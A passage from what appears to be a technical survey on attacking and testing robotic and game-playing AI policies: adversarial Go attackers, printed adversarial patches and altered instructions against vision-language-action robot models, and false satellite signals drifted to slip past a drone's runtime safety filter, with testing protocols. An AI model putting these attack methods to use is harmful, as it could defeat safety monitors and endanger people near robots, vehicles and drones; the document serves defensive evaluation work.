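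Simulated robots show the same pattern. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had. They tripped the runners instead of confusing them, which suggests that the defence had fixed only one of the runners' weaknesses.

### Attacker compute as the budget

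Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a strategy can lose, called exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a set of n players' strategies π as

e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of 1, because either could switch to paper and win. Two players who choose at random have an exploitability of 0. A player who always chooses rock would still win every game against someone who always chooses scissors, so a test against fixed opponents can give a fragile strategy a high score.

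Computers can find the best reply to a policy exactly in small games, but Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is too large for this. Testers therefore train an attacker and use its win rate as a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the quality of this estimate depends on the algorithm that trains the attacker.

A win rate also needs a budget, since anyone with enough computers could train a better Go program than KataGo and beat it without exploiting a flaw. Tseng and colleagues propose the attacker's training compute:

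C_p(π) = the least compute that trains an attacker to beat π in a share 1 − p of games

The attacker may use no more computation per move than the victim. One new attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with 5% of that program's compute, so C_0.2 is at most 5% at that level of search. The threshold should be well above 50%, since a copy of the victim wins half its games even if the victim has no flaw to exploit.

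An attacker's training effort relative to its victim's depends on the unit of measurement and on whether earlier attackers are counted. The original ring attacker used 14% of KataGo's compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate but less than 2% as many games, because games against a deeply searching opponent take more computation. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used 9%, including the earlier attackers it was built from. Its final stage alone took 293 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.7%. Someone who starts from a published attacker needs to run only that final stage, so a report should give both the total and the final-stage figure.

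### Testing with a newly trained attacker

A tester can turn these results into the following procedure:

1. Freeze the finished policy with every defence switched on, and set its search to the level it will use in practice.
2. State what the attacker can access and how much compute it may use, for example 10% of the policy's own training compute.
3. Train several attackers, some from random starting weights and some from known attacks. Start each against a weakened version of the policy, and strengthen that version as the attacker improves.
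4. Examine how the attackers win. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers learned to drag games out to the move limit, so they began scoring such games as losses for the attacker.
5. Measure win rates in new games, at several levels of search. Include older attackers, ordinary opponents and opponents that act at random.
6. Plot each attacker's win rate against its compute, and report the least compute that reaches the chosen threshold.
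7. If anyone changes the policy in response, return to the first step and train new attackers.

Step 3 calls for several attackers because training can get stuck. Two attackers trained against the program from the nine rounds stopped improving and won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. A tester who tried only those two would have called the program robust at that level, but a third attacker won 59%. Even when an attacker stops improving, that doesn't prove the program is robust, since the original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

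Ordinary opponents help to distinguish exploitation from better play. The older KataGo version beat the program from the nine rounds more often than that third attacker did, simply because it was stronger. An attacker that beats the policy but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a flaw. When comparing two defences, the tester should also use the same training algorithm and settings for the attackers against each, as *Reinforcement Learning* recommends.

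The procedure takes far more computation than defending against a known attack. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defended program took 282, so a developer who stops after the defence skips most of the computation.

### Zero-sum games and unlimited practice

One objection is that these experiments favour the attacker. The games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas most people on a road don't want to make a car fail. The attacker can also practise without limit against an opponent that never changes.

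The objection is right about how often such attacks are likely to happen, but less convincing about whether the policies are flawed. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best policy can be exploitable when cooperation matters. For example, a self-driving car should stop for pedestrians, even though this lets a prankster block it by standing in the road all day. The Go program was trained only to beat its opponent, so the need to cooperate can't explain why it lost to a player whom amateurs can beat.

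The task also does not have to be a contest. Lim and Soh's robot was only moving boxes, and the attacker made the situation zero-sum by choosing to minimise the robot's return. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers who control neutral agents in settings with several parties. In that study, retraining the victims against three fixed attackers failed to converge and made the victims worse at their normal task.

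The need for practice limits some attackers. The ring attacker needed about a million games, which nobody could play against a physical car. But anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, and anyone with a copy of a robot's software and a simulator can do the same. It is also realistic to assume that the victim stays fixed, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning, so that attackers no longer have a fixed target.

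Keeping the policy secret limits how much attackers can practice against it but doesn't prevent attacks. The ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. Pelrine did far better on the public server after studying game records. An owner who relies on secrecy should therefore also test the policy against attackers trained on similar systems and against people who have studied how those attackers win.

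## Physical tampering with robots and vehicles

An attacker can mislead a robot's policy by leaving a stationary object in the camera's view, such as a printed square of colours on the workbench. The pattern, called an adversarial patch, makes the policy act badly even though the camera works correctly and nobody edits its feed. An attacker with a transmitter can also falsify the satellite signals that a drone or car uses to work out its position.

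### A budget of area, position and visibility

Most of the attackers described so far compute a new alteration for every observation. Someone who prints a patch chooses one pattern in advance, and it has to keep working while the camera moves, the light changes and the robot's own arm passes in front of it. The perturbation set B(s) then contains only the frames that the camera could record in state s with a permitted patch in view. If C(s, p, T) is the frame with pattern p at position T, the attacker looks for the p that minimises

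the average success rate of episodes in which the policy receives C(sₜ, p, T) at every step t

where the average covers all the tasks, starting positions and lighting in which the patch has to work.

A printer can produce almost any colour, so a limit on the change per pixel barely constrains the attacker inside the patch. The attacker is constrained more by the patch's area, where it can be placed, and how often the camera has a clear view of it. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. Over three colour channels, it can change 7,500 numbers by up to the full brightness range, so the change can have an L2 size of up to 87 in a single frame. The certificates described earlier covered budgets of around 0.2 for a whole episode.

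Distance also matters because the area a patch covers in the image falls with the square of its distance from the camera. A sign that fills 5% of the frame at 5 m fills 1.25% at 10 m.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent patch studies attack vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output robot movements. A movement is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The most common target is OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. World action models are similar to VLAs but also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

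These policies learn largely from recorded demonstrations, so testers usually measure the task success rate instead of a return. The usual test is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, which cover spatial relations (Spatial), identifying objects (Object), different goals (Goal), and tasks with several stages (Long). The success rate doesn't measure how severe a failure is, so a robot that freezes scores the same as one that knocks a glass off the table. None of the five studies below includes collisions in its main results.

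### Five studies from 2025 and 2026

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one patch works on policies the attacker has never accessed. They optimised patches on OpenVLA and tried them on OpenVLA-OFT, a version retrained with a different recipe, and on π0, which has a different architecture and training data. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared patches with image noise and with altered instructions.

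In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used patches that rely on only the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode and stay in place for the rest. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating model to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures and steer the robot towards one chosen action, such as staying still. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed the patch under an object the robot had to handle.

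The table gives task success rates, converted from failure rates where necessary. They are averages over the four LIBERO suites unless the cell mentions a real arm.

| Study | Models and access | Clean success | Attacked success | Real-robot trials | Defences tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT and π0, no access | OpenVLA-OFT 97–98%, π0 92% | OpenVLA-OFT 6–62%, π0 84–86% | Three tasks, three runs each | None |
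| Yan and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenVLA, full access for patches and some instructions, none for the rest | Not reported | Patches 0–25%, altered instructions 18–60% | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenVLA and Hume, partial access | Real arm 72% and 58%, simulation not reported | OpenVLA 19%, Hume 16%, real arm 12% and 8% | 50 per task and condition | JPEG compression, blur |
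| Han and colleagues, August 2026 | OpenVLA and π0-FAST, full access or queries only | OpenVLA 77%, π0-FAST 86% | Full access 0%, queries only 14–21% and 0% | Demonstration without a trial count | JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, noise |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | FastWAM with full access, four other policies with none | 93–99% | 24–50% | Printed patches, no count in the main text | None |

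The two studies without clean rates in simulation are the hardest to interpret. Lu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 46% of Long episodes and 15% of Spatial episodes without any patch. Yan and colleagues report a 21% failure rate on Spatial under one kind of image noise, only six points above that 15%, so the noise may have had little effect. Yan and colleagues also stopped every episode after 200 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 520 on Long, so some of the long tasks in Yan and colleagues' tests may have run out of time. Wang and colleagues report that one older attack, based on ten frames, made OpenVLA fail only 12% of Long episodes. Lu and colleagues measured a 46% failure rate on Long without a patch, so the two teams must have tested or scored the policy under different conditions.

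### How much of the damage comes from the pattern

Any unfamiliar object on the table can confuse a policy, so the attacker's pattern may not have caused the whole drop from the clean success rate. Han and colleagues checked this with ordinary, unoptimised pictures. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 60.5%, and on the Object suite from 88% to 62%. Patches optimised with full access to the model reduced the success rate to zero.

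Liu and colleagues ran this check on five policies, with 400 simulated episodes per policy and condition. They used a 25 cm × 25 cm patch and optimised it on FastWAM alone. For the placement test, they moved the same patch to three fixed tabletop positions unrelated to the task. The results table gives success rates for one of their two optimised patches.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch elsewhere |
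|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 35% | 76–85% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% | 80–91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% | 77–88% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% | 75–86% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% | 50–77% |

For FastWAM, the random patch alone accounts for 55% of the loss. On the Spatial suite, it did slightly more damage than the optimised patch (55% success with the random patch, 58% with the optimised one). A random patch under the object also harmed FastWAM more than the optimised patch did anywhere else on the table, so position mattered more than pattern for this policy. For LaWAM, the random patch accounts for only 12% of the loss, and the optimised pattern caused most of the rest. A study that did not test an unoptimised patch in the same place could not separate the effect of position from that of pattern.

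The patch's position seems to give an attacker some control over which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. With the patch from the table above, only 10 of 300 episodes then succeeded, and in 253 of the 290 failures the robot still handled the first object correctly. But a robot that follows its instruction in order will usually finish with the first object before any late failure, whatever the cause. Testing a random patch under the second object in the same six tasks would help to separate these explanations, but the reported comparison doesn't include one.

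All nine of Lu and colleagues' runs on a real robot ended in failure, wherever they placed their patch. Because the success rate was zero at every position, these runs can't show whether position matters, though Lu and colleagues reported that it made no difference.

### Results for different areas and levels of access

Patch area measures the strength of the attack, as ε did in earlier sections, and success should fall as the area grows. Lu and colleagues varied the area of a patch transferred to OpenVLA-OFT, and the success rate fell from 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%. Han and colleagues had full access to OpenVLA and needed a much smaller patch on the Spatial suite. Their patch had a modest effect at 1% of the image or less, but made the robot fail 77% of episodes at 2% and 99% at 5%. Any claim that a policy withstands patches therefore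 needs to specify the patch area and the attacker's level of access to the model.

Attackers without access to the target policy did well when it was related to the policy they had practised on. By November 2025, a patch made on OpenVLA had cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98% to 6%, but that of π0 only from 92% to 86%. A year later, Liu and colleagues adapted the same method to FastWAM and put the patch under the task object. π0 then succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 76% with a random patch. A patch made with their own method lowered this to 24%. The earlier π0 result had depended on the policy used for practice and the patch's placement, so it was weak evidence that π0 was safe from transferred patches.

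Han and colleagues by default allowed attackers who could only query the policy about 200,000 queries per patch. Each query returned the predicted movements for an image and an instruction. The researchers also measured the share of steps that matched the attacker's chosen action, which rose from 25% without a patch to 67% with queries only and 82% with full access. The 25% is a useful baseline because a robot sometimes stays still during normal work.

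### Altered instructions

A VLA also takes text instructions, which give an attacker a second channel. With full access to OpenVLA, Yan and colleagues searched for replacement words in the instruction that changed the robot's movements most. Without access, they added text before or after the instruction. Adding a string of meaningless code at the end made the robot fail 82% of episodes on average, compared with 79% for the strongest full-access search. The code doesn't change the task for a human reader, so a robust policy should ignore it.

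Other alterations in the study do change the task. In one example, the instruction refers to "the one" instead of "the black bowl", and the robot picks up the wrong object. In another, a negation replaces the reference to the middle drawer. A person who received these instructions might also get the original task wrong. Counting such errors as failures of robustness penalizes the policy for following the text it received. Similarly, a car can't be expected to stop for a pedestrian whom an attacker has erased from its only camera. Protecting the robot would require a trusted copy of the instruction or a way to check with the person who gave it.

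Changing the image and the instruction together so that they no longer matched caused the highest failure rates in the study, between 96% and 100%. A patch on the robot's arm reached 100% by itself, so these tests can't show how much the combination adds.

### Filters against patches

The defences in these studies process the image before the policy receives it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate from 81% to 79%, and blur to 80%. Han and colleagues compressed images so strongly that much of the detail disappeared, and OpenVLA still failed 90% of episodes. Noise and a reduced number of colour levels left the failure rate at 98% or more.

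These filters target fine detail, but a patch is a large, visible object that survives moderate compression. The attackers also didn't have to adapt their patches to the filters, and doing so could only make the results worse for the defender. The five studies show that simple filters fail, but none tested a policy trained to resist patches or a system that detects and masks them, so they don't show whether stronger defences would work.

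### From the simulator to a real arm

Some published labels make the evidence for physical attacks look stronger than it is. The columns headed "Physical" in Lu and colleagues' paper contain scores from the LIBERO simulator for patches optimised on a model trained with real-robot recordings. Han and colleagues use the word in a similar way. Most of the simulated tests paste the patch into the camera image. Liu and colleagues instead placed it in the simulated scene, so that two cameras recorded it from different angles and objects could hide parts of it.

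Testing on a real arm adds printing errors, reflections, motion blur and clutter. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot's motion smoothing and mechanics can also compensate for some wrong decisions. In their real-robot test, the robot failed all nine runs with the patch, three on each of three tasks. If the runs were independent, the true success rate with the patch could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

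Han and colleagues designed a better demonstration. A Franka arm was placing a slice of bread in a basket, and it stopped when someone put the printed patch in view. It resumed when the person took the patch away and stopped again when the patch returned. Repeating the change within one episode makes a coincidental fault unlikely, but any unfamiliar picture might also have stopped the arm. Without a trial count, readers can't estimate how often the attack works.

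The best quantitative evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm with an overhead camera. They mounted a printed patch, 18 cm on each side, on a stand facing the camera. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from their results.

| Task | Condition | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | No patch | 36 of 50 | 58–83% |
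| Put a bottle into a pot | Patch | 6 of 50 | 6–24% |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | No patch | 29 of 50 | 44–71% |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | Patch | 4 of 50 | 3–19% |

The intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the drop. However, the experiment didn't test a harmless patch on the same stand. In the simulated studies, the largest average loss from a harmless patch was 33 points, for FastWAM. A loss of that size would have reduced success on the bottle task from 72% to 39%, still well above 12%. The optimised pattern therefore probably did harm of its own, but the 60-point drop may overstate how much.

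### Why a wrong perception doesn't always cause a crash

A patch that fools a vehicle's camera in most frames may still fail to cause a crash, because the vehicle usually has several chances to detect an object. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stop sign that an attacker has altered. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 m, to stop. If the sign becomes readable at 60 m and the camera records ten frames per second, it records 27 frames before the car must brake. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently each time, hides it in all 27 only about 6% of the time.

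If the car's designers make it brake only after it recognises the sign in three consecutive frames, to avoid false alarms, the same attack succeeds about 98% of the time. A test on recorded frames would give 90% in both cases, so it wouldn't predict either result. Errors in successive frames are also rarely independent, because the viewpoint and light change little within a tenth of a second. If the patch works from every distance beyond 19 m, the car won't stop in time under either rule.

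Testers therefore need to run driving policies in closed loop, where each action changes the next camera frame. The test should count collisions and missed stops as well as frames that produce wrong outputs. It should also include other traffic's reactions, since one false braking command on a motorway could cause an accident even if the car corrects the error a moment later.

The results for robot arms are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found the Spatial suite harder to disrupt than most, which they attribute to its short, constrained movements, which let the robot correct small deviations before the episode ends. When they used 30 frames, their patches caused failure in 74% of episodes on Spatial and 87% on Long, where deviations can accumulate.

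### False position signals

Many drones fly with a runtime safety filter, a separate program that checks each command from the policy and replaces any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. The filter is only as reliable as its position reading. Suppose it keeps the drone at least 3 m from a wall according to satellite navigation. If the reading is wrong by at most 2 m, as the filter's design assumes, the true clearance is at least 1 m. But if someone transmits a false signal that shifts the reading by 3 m, the drone can touch the wall while the position reading used by both the policy and the filter still shows a safe distance.

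Faults and attackers produce different errors, so testing a policy against one provides little evidence of how it handles the other. Buildings and interference can make satellite position readings noisy or interrupt them. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m, averaging 25 readings reduces this to 0.2 m. If the receiver loses its signal, it can trigger a warning that makes the filter widen its error margin. An attacker can shift all the readings in the same direction, which averaging doesn't remove, while keeping the signal strong enough to avoid triggering the warning.

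A drone can compare satellite readings with position estimates from its accelerometers, but these estimates drift. A constant acceleration error b grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With b = 0.05 m/s², the error is 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 10 m after 20. A monitor that allows for this error will also accept a false satellite signal that drifts at the same rate. Such a signal uses up the filter's 3 m margin in about 11 seconds. An independent sensor that measures the distance to the wall would expose the drift.

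Testers should run one set of trials with noise and signal loss, and another with drifts chosen using knowledge of the monitor. Broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors could endanger other users, so testers can add the error in software or broadcast inside a shielded room.

### A protocol for physical tests

The weaknesses of the published trials suggest the following procedure for a patch test:

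1. State the largest area of the patch, the places where an attacker could put it, the distance and angle of the camera, and what the attacker knows about the policy. Fix the scoring rule and time limit before the first trial.
2. Run each task without a patch, with a harmless patch, and with the attack patch. Print both patches on the same material at the same size, because a sheet under an object can also affect how the gripper picks it up.
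3. Put both patches in the same set of positions, including some beside or under the task objects and some far from them. Report each position separately, since an average could hide the one that an attacker would choose.
4. Vary the light, the starting positions and the camera angle within the range expected in use. Test at least some combinations that nobody used when optimising the patch.
5. Mix the conditions in random order. If all the attacked trials come last, a worn gripper or a shifted camera could lower the success rate too. Someone who doesn't know which patch was present should score the videos.
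6. Record what happened in each failure: no movement, the wrong object, a dropped object, a collision or excessive force. Give the number of trials and a confidence interval for every rate.
7. If the system has a defence, optimise a new patch with the defence switched on, and measure how often the defence disrupts normal work.

As with training runs, the number of trials depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. For success rates p₁ with the harmless patch and p₂ with the attack patch, each condition needs roughly

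n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. To distinguish 60% from 12%, about 12 trials per condition are enough, although with so few trials the formula is only approximate. To distinguish 60% from 40% takes about 94. A short test can therefore confirm a devastating attack, but it can't support a claim that a patch is harmless. Fifty trials in one position under one lamp are also worth less than the formula suggests when the claim covers a whole building, and a tester with a fixed number of hours should spread the trials over more positions and lighting conditions.
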